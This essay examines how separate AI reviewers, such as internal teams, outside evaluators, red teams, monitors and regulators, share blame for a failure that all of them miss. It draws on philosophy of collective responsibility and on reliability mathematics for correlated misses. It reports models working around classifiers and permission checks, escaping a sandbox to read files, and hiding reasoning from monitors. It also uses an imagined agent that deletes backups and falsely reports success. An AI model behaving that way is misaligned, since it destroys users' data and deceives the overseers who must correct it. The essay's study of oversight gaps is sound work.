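# Whether AI auditors and overseers who work separately share responsibility for a failure they all miss

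## Who checks an AI system, and what it means to be responsible for a missed failure

The developer's own staff test a large AI model, outside specialists test it under contract, volunteers try to break it, other AI models watch what it does, and in some places a government office can demand to examine it. Here, "reviewer" means any person, body or AI system that checks an AI system for failures. Reviewers mostly work separately, and none directs the rest. A dangerous fault can therefore get past every reviewer who could have caught it, because nobody noticed it or nobody acted on it. This is a shared miss, and it is an open question who should answer for the harm.

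### One model, from training to public use

Heron is an imaginary model that a large developer trains over several months, then sells as a chatbot and as a coding agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a customer's computers by itself. Its path to release can follow the real one that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stronger and weaker safeguards.

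The developer's own safety and security teams test Heron first. They test snapshots, which are copies saved at various points in training, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can't tell how well a model could answer dangerous questions if it refuses them. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. Internal staff see more than anyone else, but the developer pays their salaries and its leadership decides when to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks, describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. A safety team can object, but the leadership decides how much weight to give the objection.

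Before launch, the developer's employees already use Heron for their own work, while a monitor (an automated tool, often an AI model itself) follows the system's activity and raises alerts. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, this kind of monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. After launch, classifiers (smaller AI models that sort requests into safe and unsafe) screen the public's requests. The developer also pays for all of this. A classifier can stop a single answer but not a release, and it sometimes blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

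Outside evaluators are firms, nonprofits and public institutes that test what a model can do or tends to do. The developer gives them access and often funds them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In return, some of them get early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. Anthropic describes outside input as contributing to its launch decision, so evaluators advise on the release rather than decide it. This holds even for a state body. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos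 5.1 before release. Some evaluators have recently been embedded in a company, with access similar to an employee's, but Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Unlike an evaluator, an auditor judges by a stated standard and issues an opinion at the end.

Red teams try to make Heron fail. Some are experts whom the developer recruits, and others are volunteers working on the public product. They usually see little besides the model's answers, and they can only report what they find. Their verdicts also vary a good deal from person to person, so when one red teamer finds no failure, that is weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it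 0.

A certifier may never examine Heron itself. But if a manufacturer builds it into a medical device for sale in the European Union, a private certifier called a notified body may have to examine that device. The manufacturer pays the certifier, which sees the device and its technical file and can keep the device off the market by refusing a certificate. Most of this has yet to happen for AI. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

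Regulators are publicly funded and hold the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission. The Office prefers to talk to developers before using these powers, and none of them requires Heron to get approval before launch. The United States does not formally require approval either. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 expressly creates no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but it does set up classified tests and a government-run review window before release, according to another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026). The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News'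 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers. It is hard to fault a reviewer for neglecting a task when outsiders cannot find out whether the reviewer was assigned it.

US export controls took two AI models off the market in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The researchers who found the flaw had no power over the release, but the government did and acted on their report. The earlier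 reviewers may not have missed anything serious, since Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

Suppose that Heron, working as a coding agent, sometimes deletes a customer's backups to free disk space and then reports the task complete. Every reviewer misses this, and several firms lose their records. Asking whether the outside evaluator is responsible combines five questions. Did the evaluator help cause the loss? Did it have a duty to look for this fault? Can anyone fairly blame it? Is it liable, meaning that the law requires it to pay or suffer a penalty? Is it accountable, meaning that it must explain its conduct to a body that can impose consequences?

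Suppose the developer hired the evaluator only to find out whether Heron helps people make weapons. The evaluator did careful work and found nothing alarming, and its clean report convinced a hesitant board to launch. The evaluator is then a cause of the loss, since Heron would not have been launched without the report. But it deserves no blame, because checking whether Heron deletes backups was never its job, so it had no duty to catch that failure.

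If the contract also covers coding agents, the evaluator has a duty to test them. Suppose the developer hands over a three-week-old snapshot from before the fault appeared, and the evaluator tests it as well as anyone could. The evaluator is still blameless. If it instead receives the final version and skips the long test runs because the deadline is close, it is to blame. Even then, it may owe the customers nothing, because it has no contract with them and the law may recognise no other claim. A legislature could also make evaluators pay for whatever they miss, however careful they were, which would be liability without blame.

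Accountability can be separate from all of these. A regulator might summon the evaluator, hear about the old snapshot and clear the evaluator. The evaluator that skipped its tests might never have to explain itself to anyone except the developer, because it works under a non-disclosure agreement and no authority oversees it.

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports that many commenters wanted accountability to follow an AI system through its whole life and to fall on each participant according to their role. The agency counted evaluators and testers among the participants but left others to decide how large each share should be.

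### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its current name, the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by holding the person at the top or the whole group responsible. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility and that it is better to keep asking about individuals' responsibility.

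Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) restates the test that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying this test largely means rejecting bad excuses, and a reviewer of Heron could offer most of the ones Thompson discusses.

One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if this clears one person, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. A reviewer's version would be that everyone else missed the fault too. If a single warning would have stopped the launch, this excuse fails, because every reviewer's silence was necessary for the harm. The excuse is stronger if the developer had only two reviewers and would have acted only if both had warned it. Either reviewer can then truthfully say that speaking up alone would have changed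 nothing. For such cases, Thompson loosens the test of causation so that an omission still counts if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause, and each reviewer's silence meets that condition.

Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. It is negligent if a competent person should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even without foreseeing the exact event. Even if the evaluator never imagined that an agent would delete backups, it was negligent if people in its field knew that agents take destructive shortcuts. People who say they had no choice usually had only poor choices. An evaluator with ten days and an old snapshot of the model could still have written on the first page of its report that it had not tested the final version.

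Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received their fair share of blame, the harm may still look far larger than the shares combined. He proposes naming particular people in advance as overseers, whose job is to watch how an organisation is structured and get its defects corrected. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but he admits that the two conflict, since inside knowledge tends to come from closeness to the organisation.

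Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called conclusions that there is a shortfall "too quick" and traced them mainly to faulty method. They have a point, at least about reviewers. It is not obvious that individual shares of blame should add up to the size of a disaster, since an hour's carelessness can allow an enormous loss without becoming a more serious fault.

Officials in one department, like Thompson's, have a common superior who can at least be made to draw up a list of who checks what. Heron's reviewers (the internal team, the evaluator, the volunteer red teamer and the AI Office) have no common superior, which makes the problem worse. The developer comes closest, since it hires most of them, but it is also the party they are checking.

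### Three ways for everyone to miss

Sometimes a failure is missed because of a coverage gap, meaning nobody was assigned to look for it. One team tested Heron for weapons knowledge, another tested it for hacking, and classifiers screened what the public typed, but no one left the agent running for hours on a nearly full disk. Every reviewer may have done its whole duty, so there is little to blame them for, and we have to look at whoever divided up the work. Often that is the developer, which according to Brundage and colleagues can substantially influence the scope of any assessment that uses non-public information. They also warn of reviewers who test one component in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole system. When every partial report seems complete, a gap is easy to overlook.

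In other cases, every team tests the system and they all miss the fault. Five teams might all have run Heron on long coding tasks with ample disk space, or used the same AI model to grade the results, and that grader accepted "task complete" without checking. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Blame then depends on whether a competent reviewer would have noticed the fault, or at least the shared weakness, so it is possible that none of the five teams is to blame. Reliance on a model's written reasoning could be such a weakness in practice. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, reviewers who depend on reading that reasoning could all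 miss the same failure.

Sometimes somebody notices the failure but nobody acts on it. A volunteer reports a vanished folder and a busy employee files it as a user error. A monitor raises an alert that no one opens. An evaluator notices something odd outside the scope of its contract, and its non-disclosure agreement keeps it from telling the other evaluators. Whoever received the warning can no longer plead ignorance, so responsibility depends on who had the power to act on it and what they did. This can be hard to judge even afterwards, because most warnings deserve little response. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. The checks worked if that rating was right, but if it was wrong, the company let pass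 a failure that its partner had seen in time.

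## Bystanders who could have acted together: can an unorganised group be to blame?

Heron's reviewers know of one another, but they don't meet as a group and have no way to make decisions together. If several notice a fault and all keep quiet, people will say that "they" let it through, though it isn't clear that "they" refers to anything that can be to blame. Philosophers have argued about this since 1970, when Virginia Held published "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?", a paper about strangers who stand by while someone comes to harm.

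*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) retells Held's best-known case with a small change. A bully is beating up a defenceless passenger in a nearly empty subway car. He is stronger than any one of the witnesses, so anyone who steps in alone will probably get hurt, but two of them could stop him with a little coordination. Nobody intervenes. Held concluded that in such cases the strangers, as a collection, are responsible for a "failure to act as a group". She required that the right action be "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome "clearly favorable" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass*, 2021).

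The right way to carry out a rescue is often less obvious. People who find someone trapped may disagree about what to lift first, and the victim may die while they argue. Held accepted that in some such cases nobody is responsible for failing to take the action an organised group should have taken. She still thought the group of strangers could be responsible for "failing to transform itself into an organized group" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, 2005), because, had they tried, they could have agreed on a way to decide.

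The more realistic charge against reviewers is usually that they failed to compare notes. Suppose one has a complaint about a missing folder, another has an odd line in a log, and a third has a test run that finished suspiciously early. None of them has an obvious reason to object, whereas if all three had watched Heron delete a customer's backups, they clearly should tell the developer.

Stanley Bates replied to Held in 1971 that her strangers were not very random, since they faced the same challenge and could talk to one another. His point makes Held's view harder to apply to the reviewers, because an evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement may be less free to talk to other evaluators than a passenger is to talk to the person in the next seat.

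Held also believed that if a collection is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible for it, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid objects with the example of a passenger who does everything right. She calls the police, asks the other passengers for help and looks for someone to act with her, but they avoid her eye. She belongs to the collection that failed to act, yet she seems to deserve no blame at all. Schmid proposes that the failure belongs to all the passengers, provided they are jointly aware of it as theirs, but that the blame falls on those who refused. An evaluator that urged the others to object jointly and got no answer would be in her position.

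### Groups that cannot decide

Most philosophers who write about collective responsibility reject Held's conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They rely on Peter French's distinction between an aggregate, which is "merely a collection of people", and a conglomerate, an organisation whose identity is more than the sum of its members' identities. Unlike a crowd on a platform, a conglomerate has a procedure for choosing what to do, standards of conduct that it enforces on its members, and defined roles that carry powers. These give it something like purposes of its own, so it can be at fault.

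The developer and the evaluation firm are both conglomerates in French's sense, and either can be to blame. Together, the developer's safety team, the evaluation firm, some volunteers and a regulator are an aggregate, so there is no further party to blame once each has answered for its own conduct. Some critics go further than French and argue that even organisations cannot be morally at fault, because only individuals make moral choices.

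A practical problem with blaming a group merely because its members did nothing is that too many groups qualify. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines someone trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. If nobody lifts it, every pair of people who stayed away is equally involved causally in the death, including pairs who had never heard of the accident. Torbjörn Tännsjö had suggested that it can be fair to punish groups merely for what they cause, as the law does under strict liability. Petersson answers that strict liability deliberately sets fault aside for the sake of compensation and prevention, so it cannot show that anyone deserves blame.

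Petersson thinks a loose group can sometimes be to blame, if its members see themselves as part of one unit and this helps explain how they behave. An evaluator that regards its tests as one layer of a common defence would meet this condition, but a firm that regards them as a product for a client might not. The problem is that a reviewer could then escape shared blame by taking a narrow view of its job.

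Collins's *Group duties* (2019) gives the most developed version of the case against Held. It divides groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations. Collectives have a group-level procedure for making decisions, and they can have duties. Coalitions share a goal but have no such procedure, and combinations have neither. Collins argues that coalitions and combinations cannot have duties as groups, although their members can. Members of a combination should each do the best they can, given what they expect the others to do. Members of a coalition should, as Collins puts it, "we-reason", which means doing their part of a common plan on the presumption that the others will do theirs.

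Heron's reviewers are a coalition if they all want to keep dangerous faults from reaching the public. They are a combination if one wants that, another wants to complete a contract and a third wants to win a prize for finding bugs. In a combination, a reviewer who expects the rest to stay silent may have a good reason to save the effort of a useless objection, but this is not a good reason in a coalition, because each member should object on the presumption that the others will too.

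*Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (Collins, 2013) proposes a duty to organise when only an organised body could do what is needed and no such body exists. Individuals must take steps towards forming a collective, and once it exists, the collective has the duty to act. For reviewers, those steps might be keeping a shared list of unexplained incidents and agreeing who calls a meeting when the list grows. On this view only moral agents can have duties, so if an automated monitor is not one, the duty to organise falls to the people who set it up and read its alerts.

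Collins's account has the advantage that every duty belongs to someone who can carry it out. But it also makes the reviewers' fault look oddly small. Heron's customers lost their records because nobody stopped the launch, yet on Collins's account they could blame the reviewers, as members of a loose group, only for never taking steps towards a joint decision.

### Obligations that nobody has alone

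Björnsson (2014), in *Essentially Shared Obligations*, defends the stronger charge with the example of Alice, Bertha and Claudia, who live around a lake and paint their boats with a solvent that they have just learned is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of the women stop polluting, and stopping is only a minor hassle. Alice cannot save the fish if the other two carry on, and if they both stop, the fish will survive whatever she does. The same holds for Bertha and Claudia, so it is hard to say that any one of them has an obligation to save the fish, even if each ought to stop polluting. Björnsson argues that they have this obligation together.

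His argument starts from individuals. He proposes that a person is obliged to do something if caring as much as morality can reasonably require would ensure, in a normal way, that the person did it. The same test works for the three women, since the fish would live if they all cared enough. On his account, they also share the blame if the fish die, because the fish would die as a result of the women caring too little, which is a common way for valuable things to come to harm.

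None of this requires a meeting or a plan. In one variation, each woman expects the fish to die anyway and stops polluting only to avoid contributing to the harm herself, and together they save the fish. In another, none of them knows that the others pollute, and Björnsson would still blame them if the fish died. His account can therefore apply to reviewers who have never spoken to one another. It would not apply to five teams that all tested Heron as carefully as anyone could ask and still missed the fault, because lack of care would not explain their failure.

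Suppose each woman knows that the others refuse to stop polluting, and that stopping alone would kill the fish sooner. Each then has a good reason to continue, yet on Björnsson's account they still share the blame for the outcome. Björnsson explains this apparent paradox by arguing that if all of them had cared enough, each would have known that the others were likely to help, and that reason for holding back would have disappeared. An evaluator could face a similar situation if the developer would respond to a lone objection by hiring a less demanding firm.

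Bill Wringe argues that an obligation of this sort is more basic than the individual duties that follow from it. It stays the same even when different people have to carry it out, and it explains many individual duties that would otherwise look unconnected. For Heron, the obligation to get a known fault reported would remain even if the developer replaced its evaluator or half the safety team resigned.

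Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, reports Wringe's argument and builds on it, but sets much narrower limits than Björnsson. One of her examples is a 2011 accident in which a motorcyclist was trapped under a burning car. A few passers-by tried and failed to lift the car before eight of them managed it. Philosophers commonly hold that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do, and no passer-by could have lifted the car alone. Schwenkenbecher extends this principle to several people together. If they can do something jointly, they can have a duty to do it jointly, and each then has a duty to contribute.

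She allows a joint duty only where acting together is fairly easy, it is clear what needs doing and who belongs to the group, and nobody has to make a disproportionate sacrifice. She holds that people who cannot communicate have no joint duty, and she expects complex tasks to need an organised body. Most loosely connected reviewers would fail these conditions. Reviewers who share a message channel and have all seen the same deleted backups might meet them, while teams in different countries who each hold a fragment of the evidence would not. When there is no joint duty, people may still have to create the conditions for one, which comes close to Collins's duty to organise. *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher's later reply to Collins, suggests looking first at what people know and then at what type of group they form. This suits reviewers well, since firms that have no contact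 with each other may share a message channel a few months later.

### Three silent reviewers

All these views leave open whether any one reviewer's silence contributed to the harm. Suppose a member of the developer's safety team, an outside evaluator and a volunteer red teamer have each seen Heron delete backups. Each could object, but all three stay silent, and the developer releases Heron.

Under the usual test for causation, which lawyers call the "but for" test, a person's conduct caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a single objection would have blocked the release, each failure to object was a cause of it.

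Suppose the developer would have blocked the release only after two objections. If the evaluator alone had objected, the release would still have gone ahead, and the same is true of each of the others. By the "but for" test, nobody's silence caused the release, although the three silences together plainly did. Perversely, the test also gives the other two reviewers a better excuse if the red teamer stays silent as well. If the red teamer objects, either of them could have blocked the release by adding a second objection, so each one's silence is a cause.

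Braham and van Hees use a different test, which came out of legal theory. A condition counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The set must consist of conditions that were actually present and that together were enough to produce the outcome. A condition is necessary to the set if the others would not have been enough without it, even if some other set was also enough.

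Under the rule of two objections, any two silences are enough for a release, because the third reviewer cannot block it alone. The silences of the evaluator and the safety team member are therefore enough together. The safety team member's silence is not enough without the evaluator's, since the other two reviewers could both have objected, so the evaluator's silence is a cause. The same reasoning applies to each reviewer, so all three silences are causes.

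| What the reviewers do (two objections needed) | Outcome | Causes by the "but for" test | Causes by the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stay silent | Release | None | All three silences |
| Two stay silent, one objects | Release | Both silences | Both silences |
| One stays silent, two object | No release | – | – |

Braham and van Hees also require, for blame, that the person had an acceptable alternative with a higher "avoidance potential", meaning the number of realistic situations in which the person would not have been a cause of the outcome. The evaluator faces four situations, since each of the other two reviewers may object or stay silent. If the evaluator objects, it is not a cause of the release in any of them, so objecting scores four. If it stays silent, it avoids being a cause only when both of the others object, so silence scores one. If it was acceptable to ask the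 evaluator to object, then it is responsible, and the same calculation holds for the other two.

Responsibility here depends on whether the evaluator could have avoided being a cause of the release, which is easier than preventing it. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with two snipers who shoot the same victim. The first is responsible even though the second would have fired anyway, because the first could have stayed out of the killing. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who could have avoided contributing to a release is not excused by saying "they would have launched regardless."

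The NESS test can count too many omissions as causes. By its logic, if a neighbour breaks a promise to water a plant and the plant dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it is also a cause. Braham and van Hees accept that someone must first decide whose conduct to analyse, and that prior moral expectations guide this choice. For Heron, this means settling who had a duty to look at the coding agent before treating anyone's silence as a cause. Where the analysis starts also affects who shares responsibility. A committee member who voted against a decision may still share responsibility for it if the vote could not have taken place without that member's agreement to join. An evaluator that objected in private while the developer advertised the evaluator's involvement might be in a similar position.

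The calculation also needs a threshold, and developers seldom announce how many objections would stop a launch. If a board decides by its general impression of the evidence, there may be no fact about whether two worried reviewers would have been enough. Björnsson, whose own account needs no threshold, raises this difficulty for a related idea, that people belong to a responsible group only if their choice could change the outcome under some combination of the others' choices. He points out that the inhabitants of a dry city can share an obligation not to cause a severe water shortage, even though no sharp line separates a severe shortage from a mild one and no single household could turn a mild shortage into a severe one.

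### When nobody is responsible for the result

Even a careful test of this kind can end with no one to blame. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void, meaning that several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Philip Pettit gave a well-known possible example. Three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. The pay cut requires separate majority votes that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable. One worker thinks the loss is unbearable, another thinks the device is useless and the third sees no serious danger. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the pay cut goes through although all three workers oppose it. Pettit concluded that others could blame only the group.

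A release checklist could go wrong in the same way. Three reviewers vote separately on whether Heron's tests were realistic, whether its permissions are tight enough and whether its monitor works. Each reviewer answers "no" to a different question and would block Heron's release for that reason, but every item passes by two votes to one.

Braham and van Hees say that Pettit's conclusion depends on whether workers may vote against their own beliefs, a question he left out. If they may, each worker could have voted "no" on every question and avoided being a cause, so all three are responsible. If they may not, none of them had an acceptable alternative, so none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees are reluctant to ask experts to misstate their beliefs, and reviewers are there as experts. The better remedy is to add a line to the checklist for each reviewer's overall verdict, so that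 nobody has to choose between answering honestly and stopping the release.

For a large class of situations, Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure without a dictator can rule out responsibility voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The safety team might be responsible for the missing test, the evaluator for an overconfident report and the developer's board for the launch date, with nobody responsible for the loss as a whole. Thompson's worry that the shares look too small for the harm applies here too, and Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes how others have seen such a gap in the Exxon Valdez oil spill. For a customer who wants an explanation and an apology, partial answers from several people may still be better than having one person at the top take all the blame without knowing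 about any of the failures.

### What a reviewer must have known and been able to do

The calculation for the three silent reviewers assumes that they knew what each combination of their choices would lead to and were unsure only about what the others would choose. Real reviewers know much less, so more has to be true before it is fair to blame them.

Thompson's rule that negligent ignorance is no excuse applies here. Held drew a similar distinction between someone who throws an explosive through the window of a house without checking whether anyone is home and someone who rings a doorbell that, unknown to them, sets off a bomb. Only the first is responsible if someone inside dies. The evaluator that skipped its long test runs resembles the first person, and the one that received an old snapshot resembles the second. Greenberg notes in *What Does It Say About Me* that philosophers still disagree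 about the cases in between.

A reviewer can be at fault for not acting with others only if they also have some idea of what the group could do. Igneski argues in *Collective Duties of Beneficence* that an unorganised group has a duty to prevent a harm when there is evidence that it can and its members know or should know this. A volunteer who has no idea that two objections would stop a launch, or that anyone else has seen the same problem, does not meet this condition. The volunteer may still be at fault for failing to file a report, since that duty doesn't depend on the group.

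Reviewers often assume that somebody else has already raised the problem. Whether this assumption excuses them depends on their evidence for it. Schwenkenbecher considers six bystanders at an accident that needs four helpers. Each must help unless there is good reason to believe that four others are already helping, or that too few will ever join in. If all six do nothing, none of them can claim to have been one of the two who weren't needed. Likewise, when two objections are needed and nobody has seen any, none of Heron's three reviewers can claim to have been the one who wasn't needed. A reviewer is blameless if they objected, or took credible steps to organise an objection, and found that the others would not join.

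Finally, the reviewer must have had a real opportunity to object: time before the release, a way to reach someone who could stop it, and no need to make an unreasonable sacrifice. Braham and van Hees excuse a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint, even though the thief then uses it in a bank robbery. The threat of losing a client is a much weaker excuse, and the more serious the danger, the more a reviewer should be willing to risk. A non-disclosure agreement that stops an evaluator from warning the others may still allow it to warn the developer. If the evaluator warns no one, it is at fault for its own silence, but it would be much less fair to blame it for failing to organise the others. Schwenkenbecher blames a group's failure on a member who walks away and so leaves the others unable to act. By the same reasoning, a developer that forbids its reviewers to talk to one another is responsible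 for their missing what they could have discovered together.

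## Twenty-seven programs and nine AI judges: why separate reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose five reviewers test Heron without contact, and each overlooks one fault in ten. If their misses were unrelated, all five would overlook the same fault only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵), so a shared miss would be strong evidence that somebody had skipped the work. Researchers tested this kind of reasoning on computer programs in the 1980s and found it badly wrong.

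### Twenty-seven programs

Some systems that must not fail use N-version programming, which means they run several versions of the same program and act on the majority's output. Separate teams write the versions in the hope that each will fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this approach, in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification.

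Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Finally, the researchers ran all 27 programs on one million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

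Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. At those rates, two or more programs would have failed together on fewer than 130 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

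The students made the same mistakes without copying from one another. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but other students tested for only one of the two. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults.

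One explanation they offer is that compilers and ordinary testing catch the random slips, so most of the faults that remain are ones that many people make. If that is right, anyone who reviews an AI system late will have a harder time finding the remaining faults. By the time an outside evaluator sees Heron, the internal team has removed the faults that testers easily find and left the ones they tend to miss.

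Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they said their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again now that AI has made code cheap to write.

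### Some faults are harder to find than others

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained how programs could fail together even if their programmers never met. The same argument applies almost unchanged to reviewers.

Take a large pool of competent reviewers, and let *t* be the probability that one of them, picked at random, misses a particular fault. An obvious fault has a low *t* and a subtle one has a high *t*. If two reviewers from the pool work separately, they both miss that fault with probability *t* × *t*, or *t*². To get the rate for all faults, take the average of *t*². The variance of *t*, which measures how much *t* differs from fault to fault, is by definition the average of *t*² minus the square of the average of *t*. Rearranging gives:

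probability that both miss = (mean of *t*)² + variance of *t*

The first term is what we would get by assuming independence. Variance can't be negative, so on average two reviewers from the same pool never do better than independent reviewers would, and they do as well only if every fault is equally easy to miss.

Suppose that 90% of Heron's faults are easy and 10% are hard, and that each reviewer misses an easy fault with probability 0.02 and a hard one with probability 0.82. Each reviewer then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, or 10% of the faults. The average of *t*² is 0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.6724 = 0.0676, so two reviewers both miss 6.8% of the faults, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

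| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss, if misses are independent | Faults that all of them miss, with easy and hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |

It would take twelve such reviewers to get below the 1% that two independent ones would reach. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example for programs, in which a system needs 17 versions to reach a level of reliability that only five would reach if they failed independently.

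Voting can make a miss more likely. A single reviewer misses one of the hard faults with probability 0.82, but a majority vote of three reviewers misses it with probability of about 0.91, because a reviewer who notices the fault is usually outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee show that a voting system can become less reliable as versions are added if there are enough inputs on which most versions fail.

"Hard" here means hard for reviewers from that pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of failing together. Suppose Heron's second reviewer comes from a different pool, which is just as fallible but finds a different tenth of the faults hard. Each reviewer still misses 10% of the faults overall, but both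 miss the same fault only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. A difference between reviewers helps only if it changes which faults they find hard. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the causes of the shared failures and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would probably not help much.

### Reviewers that share a model

A common-cause failure can also come from a part or a stress that several safeguards share. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety. Reliability engineers measure this with the "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

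AI reviewers often share a part, because two firms can build their testing tools on the same language model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the engineers' method to this case. It grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. The first is who controls and pays the auditor. The second is the "substrate", the technical parts that the auditor shares with the system it is checking, such as the model, tools, safeguards and hosting. The third is the evidence, and whether the audited party could have altered it. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor whom a regulator appoints gets 0 if it uses the audited system's own model to read that system's account of itself. The protocol also requires a named human to sign the opinion.

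To put numbers on the substrate axis, they use the correlation between misses, *r*. It is 0 if one party's miss tells us nothing about the other's and 1 if equally fallible parties always miss together. If the two miss a fault with probabilities *a* and *b*, then:

probability that both miss = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

When both probabilities are 0.1, the square root is 0.09. The example with easy and hard faults has a correlation of 0.64, so the formula gives 0.01 + 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.0676, the same 6.8% as before. The two approaches describe the same thing, but you can't tell from the correlation alone whether both reviewers missed the fault because it was difficult or because they share a model.

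The correlation can also be turned into an effective number of reviewers, a measure that comes from survey sampling. If *n* reviewers have an average correlation of *r* between their misses, their combined judgment is about as reliable as that of this many independent reviewers:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.64, five reviewers count as 1.4 independent ones. As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand reviewers count as no more than two.

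### Nine judges

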